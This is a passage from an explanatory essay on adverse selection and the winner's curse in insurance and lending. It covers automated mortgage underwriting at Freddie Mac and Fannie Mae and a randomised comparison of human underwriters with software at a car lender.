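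## How adverse selection punishes the less accurate lender or insurer

Unlike an index fund, a lender or insurer can't rely on prices others have set, so it risks losing its good customers to better-informed rivals. This is a form of adverse selection. In the more familiar form, customers know more about their own risks than the insurer does.

### An insurer that can't tell its customers apart

In this invented example, an insurer has 500 low-risk customers with expected claims of $600 a year each and 500 high-risk customers with expected claims of $1,400. It can't tell them apart, so it charges everyone the average, $1,000. It breaks even before running costs.

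A rival then finds a way to identify the low risks and offers them a price of $700, and 300 of the 500 leave. The 700 customers who stay have expected claims of $820,000, or about $1,171 each, so the insurer loses about $171 a policy, or $120,000 in total.

The insurer has changed nothing, but each customer who left had been paying $400 more than they cost to insure, and that money had covered part of the high-risk customers' claims. The departing customers keep $90,000 of the missing $120,000 through lower premiums, and the rival earns the other $30,000.

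Raising the price doesn't solve the problem. At $1,171, the remaining low-risk customers can save $471 by leaving, up from $300. If another 100 go, the average cost rises to $1,267, and the insurer has to raise its price again. Once all the low-risk customers have left, the insurer has 500 customers who cost $1,400 each.

The insurer may get little warning from its sales figures. The rival charges its own high-risk customers about $1,400, so they can save about $400 by switching to the insurer, which charges $1,000. If 200 switch before the insurer reacts, it will have 900 customers and only a tenth less premium income, but it will lose an average of about $222 per policy.

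*Cream Skimming* (Cather, 2018) models a market in which insurers that lack the data to tell low-risk customers from high-risk ones charge both the same premium, and an innovative insurer attracts the low-risk customers with a lower one. Cather argues that the threat of losing these customers makes insurers copy successful pricing methods quickly, and gives credit-based scores and driving data in car insurance as examples.

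Thomas (2007), in *Some Novel Perspectives on Risk Classification*, agrees that rivals generally copy a new classification, and adds that the innovator's gain is therefore usually temporary. If both insurers in the example can identify the low risks, competition pushes prices towards $600 for low risks and $1,400 for high risks. Neither insurer earns more than it did at the start, and both now pay for the classification.

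Cather and Thomas disagree about whether customers gain from this kind of competition. Cather expects low-risk customers to see their lower premiums as fairer and argues that restricting new pricing data may harm many consumers. Thomas thinks it can make customers worse off as a group, and proposes judging a market by the share of all losses that insurance covers.

Thomas imagines a population of 10,000 low risks and 2,000 high risks, where high risks are four times as likely to suffer a loss. With separate prices, 5,000 low risks and 500 high risks buy insurance, which covers 39 percent of losses. With a single price, 4,000 low risks and 1,000 high risks buy it, and it covers 44 percent. But if the single price leaves only 2,500 low risks in the market, coverage falls to 36 percent. So less accurate pricing can increase the share of losses covered, provided that it doesn't drive too many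 low risks away.

### The winner's curse in lending

A lender can suffer from a rival's better judgment even if both charge the same price, because lenders also refuse applicants.

Suppose 1,000 people each want to borrow $10,000 for a year. Of these, 800 will repay and 200 will repay nothing. Two lenders test every applicant, and both approve all the good borrowers. The more accurate lender detects 80 percent of the bad ones, so it approves 40 of them. The less accurate lender detects 60 percent and approves 80. Their mistakes are independent, so only 16 bad borrowers pass both tests.

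If the less accurate lender has no competitors and charges 12 percent, it earns $960,000 in interest and loses $800,000 on defaults, so it makes $160,000 before the cost of the money it lends.

Now suppose that both lenders charge 12 percent and applicants with two approvals split evenly between them. The less accurate lender gets 400 good borrowers, 8 of the bad borrowers who passed both tests, and all 64 bad borrowers whom only its rival refused. It earns $480,000 in interest and loses $720,000 on defaults. Its profit of $160,000 has become a loss of $240,000. The more accurate lender gets 400 good borrowers and 32 bad ones, and makes $160,000.

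The less accurate lender's test works as well as it did before, but some borrowers now come to it because a better-informed rival turned them down. This is the winner's curse. If the lender raises its rate to cover the losses, the good borrowers go to the rival, while the borrowers it rejected stay because they have no other offer.

### What the theory of bank competition predicts

The standard theory begins with *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990), which models banks that use imperfect, independent tests and compete by announcing interest rates for applicants who pass. The more banks there are, the more applicants pass at least one test, so the average borrower who gets a loan is less creditworthy. If all banks charge the same rate, any of them can gain by charging slightly less, because it then gets every borrower it approves, including those its rivals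 also approved. As in most markets, the lower price attracts more customers, but here those customers are also more creditworthy on average.

Shaffer (1997), in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, calculates how the number of banks affects the share of bad borrowers when the interest rate is fixed and rejected applicants try one bank after another. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants are good and every bank's test is right 90 percent of the time. A single bank approves 720 good borrowers and 20 bad ones, so 2.7 percent of its borrowers are bad. The share rises to 4.6 percent with two banks and 18 percent with 20, close to the 20 percent that would result from lending to everybody. New banks are especially exposed to bad borrowers because they also attract people whom every older bank has refused.

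Shaffer's calculation assumes that all banks are equally accurate. *Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2022) instead analyses two lenders of unequal accuracy. As in the two-lender example above, testing is free, each lender knows how accurate the other is, both borrow at the same rate, and borrowers take the cheaper offer. The paper also assumes a maximum rate that a lender can charge.

Under these assumptions, the less accurate lender makes no profit on average. The more accurate one makes (s − w) × b for each dollar applicants want to borrow, where s and w are the shares of bad borrowers that the stronger and weaker lenders detect, and b is the share of applicants who are bad borrowers. In the example, this is (0.8 − 0.6) × 0.2, which is 4 cents per dollar, or $400 per applicant.

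At a rate of 10 percent, the less accurate lender would earn $800,000 in interest and lose $800,000 on defaults even if it won every borrower it approved, so it can't charge less without losing money. The more accurate lender can charge just under 10 percent, win every good borrower and make almost $400,000, because it avoids a $10,000 loss on each of the 40 extra bad borrowers it detects.

Each lender varies its rate unpredictably instead of settling on 10 percent, because a rival could undercut a predictable rate. The less accurate lender sometimes refuses people who passed its own test, because a pass isn't strong enough evidence when the rival may have seen a worse result. With a maximum rate of 36 percent, the formulas imply that this lender refuses about 24 percent of the people who pass its test and that good borrowers pay an average rate of about 16 percent.

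Better prediction can therefore make loans more expensive for good borrowers. If the more accurate lender improves from detecting 80 percent of bad borrowers to 95 percent, the average rate good borrowers pay rises from 16.1 to 17.0 percent. If the less accurate lender improves from 60 to 75 percent instead, the rate falls to 10.5 percent. Hauswald and Marquez (2003), in *Information Technology and Financial Services Competition*, reached a similar conclusion with a model in which one bank can test borrowers and the other cannot. In their model, interest rates and bank profits rise when technology improves a bank's ability to process information, but rates fall when it gives lenders easier access to information. They say their results also apply to insurance.

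The harshest version of the theory depends on the assumption that tests are free. According to *Interbank Competition with Costly Screening*, by Freixas, Hurkens and colleagues, banks can settle on the same rate and make a profit if each additional test costs more than the one before. Scoring software comes close to meeting the assumption because it can assess another applicant for almost nothing, but an office of underwriters has a limited number of hours. The harshest version may therefore fit a market of machines better than the market of people that came before it.

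### Two lenders that both used algorithms

Carmichael (2017), in *The Winner's Curse in an Online Lending Market*, looked for the curse in data from Lending Club and Prosper, two American online lenders that set interest rates by algorithm. Neither published applicants' names, so Carmichael matched Prosper borrowers to people whom Lending Club had rejected on the same day, in the same small city and with the same length of employment. This produced 192 matches, of which about 98 percent were probably correct.

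Prosper borrowers whom Lending Club had rejected were twice as likely to default as other Prosper borrowers with the same interest rate, loan size and term. Similarly, Lending Club borrowers whose applications Prosper had cancelled were 75 percent more likely to default, though Prosper could cancel an application because it failed to verify the applicant's income rather than because of an algorithm's prediction.

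The sample of rejected borrowers is small, and the comparison group includes people who may never have applied to Lending Club. People who apply to two lenders in one day may also need money more urgently, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the result suggests that automation doesn't end the winner's curse. Two algorithms can make different mistakes because they were trained on different data or use credit reports differently, and each lender then attracts some of the borrowers the other was right to refuse.

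### A costly reviewer and a poor predictor

The cost of human review hurts a firm without causing adverse selection. Suppose the insurer in the first example predicts as well as its rivals but spends $20 a policy on a reviewer. At a price of $1,000, it loses $20,000 a year. If it raises the price to $1,020, some customers leave, but low-risk customers have no more reason to leave than high-risk ones. The average claim stays near $1,000, so the insurer covers its costs, but with fewer customers.

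An insurer that predicts badly can't recover its losses by raising prices, because each increase leaves it with a riskier mix of customers. It also can't easily budget for those losses, since they depend on how many low-risk customers its rivals find.

Human review can make a firm more or less accurate than its competitors. If reviewers overrule good decisions, the firm pays for their time and also ends up with worse customers. If they catch what the software misses, adverse selection works in the firm's favour.

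Suppose the more accurate lender has a person review its 840 approvals for $15 each, or $12,600 in total. The reviewer catches 10 of the 40 bad borrowers and rejects no good ones. The lender now detects 85 percent of bad borrowers, which raises its profit by $100,000 before the reviewer's pay, according to He and colleagues' formula. The less accurate lender would gain nothing from an improvement that still left it less accurate than its rival, because competition would pass the benefit to borrowers through lower rates. In this model, human review is most valuable to the firm that already has the most accurate software.

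### When people see what the software misses

Adverse selection favours the lender or insurer that predicts risk more accurately, whether a person or software makes the prediction. If a rival's software charges some good applicants too much, a human underwriter who recognises them can win their business, just as the innovative insurer took the low risks.

An experiment at a large American bank suggests that people sometimes have such information. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied what happened when the bank had loan officers seek out business as well. The bank then gave more weight to hard information, meaning facts that it can record as data, and approved many applications that it would previously have rejected. Defaults rose, but partly because officers also persuaded applicants to borrow more, so the experiment doesn't isolate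 the value of the officers' judgment.

Better data can help a lender that relies on people. The economists He and Huang compare a specialised lender that learns about borrowers by dealing with them to a rival that has only hard data. The specialist's advantage often grows when the hard data become more precise or the two lenders' data become more alike. It shrinks when software turns the specialist's private knowledge into hard data. For example, a distant lender may be able to use satellite images to assess a farmer's crop, which once required a visit.

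Extra information helps only if people use it well. Thomas cites psychological experiments in which simple statistical models consistently predicted better than experts who knew more. To predict better than a model, a human underwriter therefore needs information that the model lacks and that is valuable enough to make up for using it less consistently.

### Slow customers and regulated prices

The insurer in the first example lost money because 300 customers moved. If only 30 had moved, its average cost would have been $1,012 and its loss $12 a policy, which it might have tolerated for years. Thomas describes insurers that raise renewal prices for customers who, according to statistical predictions, are unlikely to shop around. Price-comparison websites make shopping around easier. Palmowski (2017), in *A Note on VaR for the Winner's Curse*, reports that some British and American sites compare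 more than 100 insurers, and argues that an insurer now risks the winner's curse with every new policy it sells.

The pressure also depends on some firm moving first, because an insurer doesn't lose low-risk customers, such as non-smokers, until a rival offers them a lower price. By the 1950s, British doctors had established that smoking was deadly, but Thomas says life insurers still made no allowance for it some 20 years later. He suspects this was partly because many insurance executives, or their friends and families, smoked.

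Price regulation can weaken or increase the pressure on the less accurate insurer. If a regulator bans the data that the rival uses, the rival can't offer low-risk customers a $700 price, and the less accurate insurer keeps them. If the regulator limits price increases, the rival can still take those customers. With a maximum price of $1,050 and an average cost of $1,171, the less accurate insurer then loses an average of $121 per policy and would do better to stop selling.

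### When every firm buys the same score

If all lenders use the same score and the same threshold, they all refuse the same applicants, so no lender ends up with its rivals' rejects. Shaffer shows that this benefit can outweigh a large loss of accuracy. In a market of 20 banks, a shared score that is right only 53 percent of the time produces the same rate of loan losses as 20 independent tests that are each right 90 percent of the time.

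Profits also depend on the borrowers. If 80 percent of applicants are good and bad borrowers repay half of what they owe, a shared score that is right about 54 percent of the time is as profitable as the independent tests. If 90 percent are good and bad borrowers repay 80 percent, the shared score has to be right almost 90 percent of the time to match them. Shaffer therefore expects banks to find shared scores most attractive in recessions and in markets with many lenders, such as credit cards.

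Shaffer compares a market in which every bank uses the shared score with one in which none does, so the result doesn't show that competition can replace good human judgment with poor software. Suppose 19 banks use the 53 percent score and one keeps its own 90 percent test. Of 800 good applicants, the 19 banks turn away about 374, and the independent bank can approve 337 of them. It would also approve about 11 of the 106 bad applicants whom the other banks refused. Only 3 percent of the borrowers it gained this way would be bad, so the bank would have a strong reason to keep its own test.

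Governments can also narrow the gap between lenders by giving them access to the same data. Under open banking, which the European Union and Britain have introduced, customers can let other lenders see their bank records. According to He and colleagues, this lowers rates for good borrowers if it makes lenders more similar in accuracy, but all borrowers can end up worse off if it gives a newcomer with better software a large lead. Even borrowers who keep their records private may be worse off, because lenders treat a refusal to share as a sign of bad credit.

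### Retreating instead of adopting

A less accurate firm can survive without matching its rival's accuracy. The insurer in the first example could charge $1,400, keep the 500 high-risk customers and break even. Or it could leave the part of the market where the rival's information is most useful. Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues (2024), in *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?*, describe both responses among California home insurers with simpler measures of wildfire risk.

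Thomas points out that an insurer that finds a way to cover people previously considered uninsurable takes no customers from its rivals. Its rivals may copy it to earn the same profit, but they lose nothing if they don't. An insurer with experienced human underwriters could therefore specialise in these customers and do well for a long time without putting any pressure on automated insurers to hire underwriters.

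## Credit scores and automated mortgage approval

By 2002, automated systems handled about two-thirds of new American home mortgages, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006). The two most important systems, built by Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, had reached the market only seven years earlier. Both companies buy mortgages from lenders, who can use the money to make new loans. Congress chartered both companies, private shareholders owned them in the 1990s, and together they bought more than half of all home loans. Because they bore most of the loss when a borrower defaulted, they had more reason than many lenders to care about accurate underwriting.

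### How a person decided

Before the 1990s, an underwriter checked an application against fixed limits. The usual guidelines allowed a borrower to spend up to 28 percent of income on the mortgage and 36 percent on all debts. A family earning $4,000 a month could pay $1,120 on the mortgage and $1,440 on all debts. Other limits capped the loan as a share of the home's value.

Applications that met every limit were easy to decide. If the family's debts came to $1,500 a month, the underwriter had to decide whether a large down payment or a clean credit history made up for exceeding the limit. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen explain in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* that few mortgages default, so an underwriter rarely saw enough failures to learn how much each weakness mattered. If an underwriter approved 500 loans a year and 2 percent later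 failed, each year's loans would provide ten failures to learn from, and the underwriter would hear about them years afterwards, if at all.

The first programs to automate mortgage approval imitated human underwriters. Countrywide, a large lender, introduced one in 1993 based on its own experts' decisions, because it was short of qualified underwriters and wanted each employee to process more loans. Such programs were fast and consistent, but by 1995 people in the industry doubted their accuracy, since the developers had never checked whether the underwriters' reasoning was right.

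The modern FICO score, introduced in 1989, summarises a person's credit record in one number. It was designed to predict defaults on unsecured debts such as credit cards, and many lenders doubted that it would work for mortgages, where the borrower can lose a house. But Freddie Mac found that borrowers with scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those above 660. In July 1995 it urged lenders to give applicants above 660 a basic review, those between 620 and 660 a fuller one, and those below 620 a particularly detailed one. The score replaced much of the underwriter's own reading of the credit history, but a person still made the decision.

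### From old loans to a cut-off

A scoring model begins with records of thousands of past loans, including what the lender knew when it made each loan and whether the borrower repaid. A statistical method then estimates how much each fact, such as a small down payment, changes the chance of default when the other facts stay the same. The modeller converts these effects into points, and a loan's score is the sum of its points.

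The lender still has to choose a cut-off. Suppose a repaid mortgage earns $4,000 and a default costs $46,000 after the lender sells the house. The lender breaks even when 8 percent of borrowers default. If past loans with 11 to 15 risk points defaulted 7 percent of the time and those with 16 to 20 points defaulted 12 percent of the time, the lender should set the cut-off at 15 points. It would earn an average of $500 on each loan in the first group and lose an average of $2,000 on each in the second.

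Freddie Mac put its results on a one-page form, the Gold Measure Worksheet, with a limit of 15 points. Foote and colleagues use it to score three hypothetical loans.

| | Loan A | Loan B | Loan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan as a share of home value | 90% (0) | 90% (0) | 99.5% (+13) |
| Credit score | over 790 (−16) | 640 (+17) | over 790 (−16) |
| Debt payments as a share of income | over 50.5% (+30) | below 32.6% (0) | 50.5% (+18) |
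| Savings, in months of payments | 2–3 (0) | 2–3 (0) | 5 (−6) |
| Interest rate | fixed (0) | fixed (0) | adjustable (+6) |
| Total | 14 | 17 | 15 |
| Within the limit | yes | no | yes |

The old 36 percent limit would have ruled out A and C but not B. The models gave less weight to debt relative to income because borrowers usually default after losing a job or falling ill, and a low ratio when they take out the loan offers little protection against that.

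### Freddie Mac's comparison

In the mid-1990s, Freddie Mac bought about 1,000 loans from a large lender through a programme for lower-income borrowers. Its quality inspectors then reported that the loans did not meet its guidelines. Staff scored 700 of them with the worksheet in a few hours and found that about half were good enough to buy. Human underwriters took six months to review all 1,000 and also accepted about half, but they often chose different loans from those the staff had accepted using the worksheet.

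Freddie Mac then waited to see who repaid. Over the first three years, the loans that failed the worksheet went into foreclosure almost three times as often as those that passed, and fell 30 days behind nine times as often. In a 2000 account that Foote and colleagues summarise, John Straka wrote that the underwriters' ratings "performed not much better (if better) than flipping coins". The loans the underwriters rejected did about as well as the ones they accepted.

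Freddie Mac also ran the loans through two versions of Loan Prospector, the automated system it released in 1995. The delinquency figures below show how often borrowers fell 90 days behind, with the average for the whole sample set at 1.

| | Share accepted | Delinquency among accepted loans |
|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 44.8% | about 0.2 |
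| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | over 87% | 0.70 |

These figures imply that loans the 1995 version rejected went delinquent about eight times as often as those it accepted. The 1995 version provides the fairer test because Freddie Mac built the 2000 version after many of these loans had already succeeded or failed.

Freddie Mac was promoting the software, and the loans came from one lender and one programme. A person had already approved every loan, so the obvious failures were probably missing, which made the remaining loans harder to tell apart. But the same difficulty applied to the worksheet, which did much better. The exercise is also a rare test of human review, because the reviewers spent six months checking other people's earlier decisions. Their work would not have reduced Freddie Mac's losses.

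### What lenders gained, and how quickly they switched

Lenders typed an applicant's details into Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector or Fannie Mae's rival system, Desktop Underwriter, and learned how the buyer would treat the loan. Freddie Mac claimed this cut closing costs by $300 to $650 a loan, according to American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors*.

Lenders were less sure that the software saved money. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025) collected their comments from the trade press in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*. One lender said that after fees the system "doesn't appear to net any cost saving". A Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 in November 1995, and lenders also had to pay for equipment and training. American Banker's *Mortgage Lenders Find Technology, By Itself, Not Much of a Cost-Saver* put the fee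 at only about $50 per submission, but reported that the savings often disappeared once the software referred a file to a person.

The time savings were also smaller than the speed of the software suggests. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared early users with similar lenders and found that the systems cut the average time from application to closing by about four days. Rejections sped up more. Refinancing, which doesn't require anyone to move house, became much faster between 1995 and 1998, but the time to complete a purchase hardly changed across the market.

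Adoption was slow at first, and in early 1997 the two systems handled less than a quarter of eligible loans. Interest rates then fell, and in 1998 homeowners rushed to refinance. In earlier booms lenders had needed to hire many underwriters, so software that could take on extra work at once became worth its price. As on Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange, a surge in volume was much of the reason for adoption. Loan Prospector assessed 38,248 loans in 1995 and 2.07 million in 1998, according to Mortgage Daily's *9.5 Million Loans Underwritten by Loan Prospector in 2003*. Use of the two systems levelled off at just over 60 percent in 2001.

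### Who made automation pay

Lenders were free to keep underwriting by hand, except under the later scoring requirement for loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, and many did so for years. But Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae gave them a strong incentive to switch to automated underwriting. If Loan Prospector returned "accept", Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. The software also accepted loans that the published manual rules did not allow. Early reports describe approvals for borrowers whose debts took up 72 percent of their income, if they had excellent credit, large down payments or substantial savings.

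Suppose a borrower with excellent credit earns $4,000 a month and would owe $2,000 a month on all debts, or 50 percent of income. A lender using the manual limit of 36 percent would normally refuse the loan. A competitor with Loan Prospector, Freddie Mac's software, could approve it and sell it to Freddie Mac. The first lender could do the same only by using Loan Prospector too, because Freddie Mac's rules were secret and other programs couldn't certify that a loan met them. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also refused to recognise each other's systems. That tied lenders more closely to one buyer, and probably slowed adoption, since a lender that wanted to compare offers had to pay for both systems.

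This worked much like a rule that rewards automation, except that two dominant customers set it instead of a regulator. The government did influence them through a 1992 law that directed both companies to support lending to lower-income households, which easier approval helped them do. But they also had a commercial motive, since they lost money on bad loans and had evidence that underwriters couldn't identify those loans.

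Lenders seem to have found the software useful for more than selling loans to these buyers. GMAC Mortgage put nearly 80 percent of its loans through Desktop Underwriter, including some that Fannie Mae would not buy, according to American Banker's *Automated Underwriting Makes it Possible to Increase Origination Volume*. But this evidence is ambiguous, because other investors treated an "accept" as a sign of quality.

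Regulation B, the rule against discrimination in lending, mostly permitted automated underwriting rather than rewarding it as the two buyers did. Its definition of a credit scoring system in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) includes systems that a lender combines with an evaluation of other information, so a lender could keep its underwriters and still qualify. The trade site BankersOnline explains that the regulation's statistical standard matters only if the system considers an applicant's age. A system that fails the standard is still legal, but the regulation treats it like human judgment. Few mortgage lenders are likely to have automated just so they could consider age.

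### Did automated approval feed the housing boom?

Once the models could rank borrowers by risk, Freddie Mac used them to lend more. Its 2000 model accepted almost twice as many of the test loans as its 1995 model, and the accepted loans went delinquent over three times as often. Economists disagree about whether looser lending like this helped cause the boom in house prices that ended in the financial crisis.

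Foote and colleagues think automated underwriting mostly didn't drive the housing boom of the 2000s. They agree that in the 1990s the software let people borrow more relative to their incomes. In their data, this mainly helped young people with some college education, who had low incomes at the time but could expect to earn more. If looser income limits had also driven the later boom, mortgages should have grown fastest among people with low incomes. Instead, the average new mortgage grew at about the same rate at every income level. They conclude that borrowers and lenders at all levels expected house prices to keep rising.

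Johnson and Tzur-Ilan separated the effect of new lending rules from that of new technology by comparing lenders that adopted two automated systems early. Loan Prospector used statistical rules from the start, whereas early versions of Desktop Underwriter mainly automated Fannie Mae's manual guidelines. Lenders generally chose the system of whichever company already bought most of their loans. Both groups got faster processing, so any difference in their lending after 1994 probably came from the rules. The share of mortgages above 2.5 times the borrower's income rose by about two percentage points more among Loan Prospector's early users than among Desktop Underwriter's, from a base of 22 percent. A one-standard-deviation increase in the market share of Loan Prospector's early users also raised house prices by 1.8 percent over three years.

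Borrowing increased across all income levels, which weakens Foote and colleagues' argument because an even rise in mortgage sizes can come from looser standards as well as from optimism. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan add that adoption was gradual, which fits the timing of price growth better than the immediate adoption that Foote and colleagues assumed.

But the study's lending data stop in 1996, so any conclusion about the boom requires extrapolation. An earlier version, *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, attributed more than half of American house price growth between 1993 and 2002 to the new standards. The version revised in 2026 says only that the standards could have played a role in the boom's early stages. Adoption had also levelled off by 2001, about five years before prices peaked.

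The two positions overlap somewhat, since Foote, Loewenstein and Willen accepted in a 2018 version of their paper that the technology may have helped the boom grow by making it easier to act on optimistic beliefs. There is fairly good evidence that automated rules raised borrowing and house prices in the 1990s, but only weak evidence that they caused the much larger boom that followed.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also found that house prices moved together more closely in places whose lenders relied on the same systems. When thousands of lenders use two sets of rules, a revision to either set loosens or tightens credit across the country. A shared score protects lenders from applicants whom other lenders have rejected, as Shaffer showed, but it also means lenders make the same mistakes at the same time.

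### Where people still underwrite mortgages

Human underwriters now mainly handle the harder applications, which software doesn't approve. In the 1990s some lenders already ran every application through an automated underwriting system and gave their underwriters only those it didn't accept. Lenders still handle loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration this way.

This division can make human judgment more expensive for the borrowers who need it. The Minneapolis Fed warned in 1996 that borrowers in the "gray" area might have to pay fixed costs that lenders had previously spread over all applicants.

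There appears to be no reliable recent figure for the share of mortgages that people underwrite by hand. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan report that lenders used Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's system for around two-thirds of new mortgages in 2023. The remaining third is a poor estimate of manual underwriting, because other software may have assessed some of those loans, and people may have underwritten some of the two-thirds after the system referred them.

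More human underwriting would probably not help riskier borrowers. In *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024) studied a policy that increased the use of algorithms for borrowers with low credit scores and high leverage. Lending to them grew substantially with little change in the risk of default, so many people refused under the earlier process would apparently have repaid. White and higher-income borrowers gained the most.

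Software can exclude such people too. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) report that much of the lending to people with credit scores from 600 to 699 has disappeared, and recommend changes to automated underwriting, federal loan programmes and loan pricing. In principle, a lender with skilled underwriters could profit by finding the good borrowers in this group. But if Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac won't buy the loans on workable terms, the lender has to find another buyer or hold the loans for up to 30 years.

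The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, has approved newer credit scores that can reflect rent payments, according to Experian's *Legacy Credit Scoring Could Cost Lenders The Next Generation Of Homebuyers* (2026). Experian sells credit data and stands to gain from the change. Underwriters can weigh a good rent record by hand when an applicant has little other credit history, so the new scores may leave them with fewer of these cases.

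## Car loans: human underwriters tested against algorithms

American car lenders have been freer than mortgage lenders to choose how they assess applicants, because no dominant buyer of their loans told them which software to use. Some have automated almost every decision, while others still rely on people. One large lender used both human underwriters and software for about six years and assigned applications to one or the other at random, which makes car loans the most direct test of human underwriters among the nine cases.

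### A lender that began using credit records

Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, studied a company that financed used cars for people with low incomes or poor credit records. The average applicant's household earned about $28,000 a year, and almost a third of applicants had no bank account. Until June 2001 the company didn't look at credit records. Dealership staff asked about income, work and debts, often without recording the answers, and helped the customer choose a car. Every buyer had to pay at least $600 up front.

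The company then began to buy credit records and turn them into a score. It raised the minimum down payment to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest applicants and kept it the same or lowered it slightly for the safest, who could now also borrow for more expensive cars. Interest rates barely changed because the company already charged close to the legal maximum.

Profit rose by roughly $1,000 per loan, on loans that averaged about $9,000. Before the change, almost one in four high-risk applicants bought a car, and less than half as many did afterwards. People who could barely afford the minimum down payment tended to be the worst risks, so the higher minimum kept many of them out. The default rate among high-risk buyers fell from 70 to 62 percent, and profit per loan in this group rose by about $1,200.

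Low-risk applicants bought cars about as often as before, and their default rate changed little. But they took larger loans, at interest rates of nearly 30 percent, to buy cars that cost the company $431 more and sold for $1,125 more. Profit on each of these loans rose by about $1,060.

This comparison of one year with another had no control group. Unemployment was higher in the second year, which should have reduced profits, so the true gain may have been larger. The company acquired credit records and a scoring model at the same time, so it is harder to tell how much of the gain came from replacing human judgment. Even without the model, a person who could see those records might have asked risky customers for larger down payments.

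Dealership staff continued to sell cars and collect payments. In the 2009 draft, the top third of dealerships earned about $1,000 more per sale than the bottom third before scoring, and the differences persisted afterwards. The published version, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2013), concluded instead that scoring had narrowed the gap. That would make sense if some dealerships had been much worse than others at judging customers.

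Competition doesn't seem to have forced the change. Einav and colleagues knew of no notable shift in the company's market, and many company executives traced the idea to a senior colleague with a quantitative background who had joined in the late 1990s.

### Two million applications assigned at random

Most American car buyers who borrow do so through a dealer. The dealer sends the application to several lenders, which bid for the loan by offering an interest rate and a price. The dealer takes the bid that earns it the most, provided the customer accepts the terms.

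In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied a lender that bids for loans to people with poor credit. At the end of 2012, the lender introduced software that could do everything its underwriters did. It kept the underwriters and gave each new application an even chance of going to a person or to the software. In a 2021 presentation, Jansen and colleagues reported about 2 million applications, which led to about 140,000 loans. The lender rejected the other applicants or lost them to rival bidders.

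Profit here is the value of a borrower's payments minus what the lender paid for the loan, as a share of that price. Loans that people approved earned 26.4 percent, and loans that the software approved earned 2.7 percentage points more, a 10.2 percent increase. On a typical loan of about $17,800, that is roughly $480. The software's loans were also 6.8 percent less likely to default, with a default rate of about 22 percent instead of 23.5 percent.

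The lender's gain came partly at its customers' expense. The software charged 0.44 percentage points more interest than the underwriters did, on rates that averaged about 19 percent. It still made about as many loans as they did, though higher rates might be expected to lose auctions.

Many of the loans were still running when the data ended in 2019, so Jansen and colleagues had to estimate their remaining payments. The estimates probably matter little to the result, because the software's advantage was 2.5 points among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed.

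The advantage varied a great deal between types of loan:

| Loans | Software's advantage in profit (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All loans | 2.7 |
| Quarter of borrowers with the highest credit scores | 1.9 |
| Quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores | 4.1 |
| Quarter with the least debt relative to income | 1.3 |
| Quarter with the most debt relative to income | 3.6 |
| Loans at 125 percent of the car's value | 7.5 |

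*Rise of the Machines* reports that people and software performed about equally well on loans that were both low-risk and simple. Jansen and colleagues call a loan complex if its outcome is hard to predict from past data. The underwriters did worst on the difficult applications, where advocates of human underwriting often argue that experience counts.

### What the underwriters could do

The underwriters had some information the software lacked, because dealers sometimes told them things about a customer that weren't in the application. But they set prices less precisely. Jansen and colleagues explain in the paper's online appendix that underwriters used the lender's guidelines to place each loan in a risk tier, and every borrower in a tier got the same interest rate. The software put the borrower's details into an equation the lender had estimated from past defaults.

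Charging everyone in a tier the same rate exposed the lender to the winner's curse, because rivals that priced loans more precisely could undercut it on the safest borrowers in each tier. Even an underwriter who recognised those borrowers would have had trouble offering them a better rate.

Underwriters' pay also gave them a reason to win loans the lender would have been better off without. Indarte (2021) notes in *Rise of the Machines*, a set of comments on the study, that they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. They got the $41 as soon as they won the loan, but a default might come two years later.

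The lender's underwriters needed an exception, and had to charge more, to lend a high-risk customer more than 125 percent of a car's value. For a $16,000 car, the limit was $20,000, so an underwriter could offer a competitive rate on a loan of $19,900 but not on one of $20,200. Human-approved loans clustered just below the limit, and those borrowers had lower credit scores, more debt and more past bankruptcies than the underwriters' other customers. For loans at the limit, the software's default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters'.

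Indarte asks whether the way the lender paid underwriters also explains their poor results on complex loans. If these loans are easier to manipulate, underwriters may have been responding to their incentives rather than struggling to judge the loans. Jansen and colleagues think both incentives and limited attention played a part.

So the experiment compared two complete systems, one made up of people, broad price tiers and a commission, and the other an equation. The lender might have closed some of the gap by showing underwriters the equation's estimate and paying them only for loans that performed well. It didn't test that, and nobody reviewed the software's decisions, so we can't tell from the result what a human reviewer would have added.

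### How far one lender's results apply

Indarte would have liked data on rejected applicants, which would help confirm that the lender assigned applications at random. She also doubts that the result applies to small business loans, where facts that don't appear in a credit file may matter more.

The extra profit might also shrink if every lender used such software, because equally accurate lenders would compete and pass much of the gain to borrowers. A lender that still relied on underwriters like these would then earn less than before its rivals automated.

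This lender replaced people slowly. An early draft of *Human vs. Machine* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) mentions that the lender sent more applications to the software near the end of the period, as managers became more confident in it. The lender employed underwriters for years while continuously measuring how much they were costing it.

The data also end before the pandemic. The software learned from past loans, and the economy didn't change enough during the experiment to make those loans a bad guide to new ones.

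### Did automated decisions fail in the pandemic?

The working paper *When Models Fail* (Khoei 2025) examines what happened when the economy did change suddenly. Lenders that package car loans into publicly traded securities must report each loan to the SEC, including whether a person or software approved it. Khoei used these reports on loans made from 2018 to 2022.

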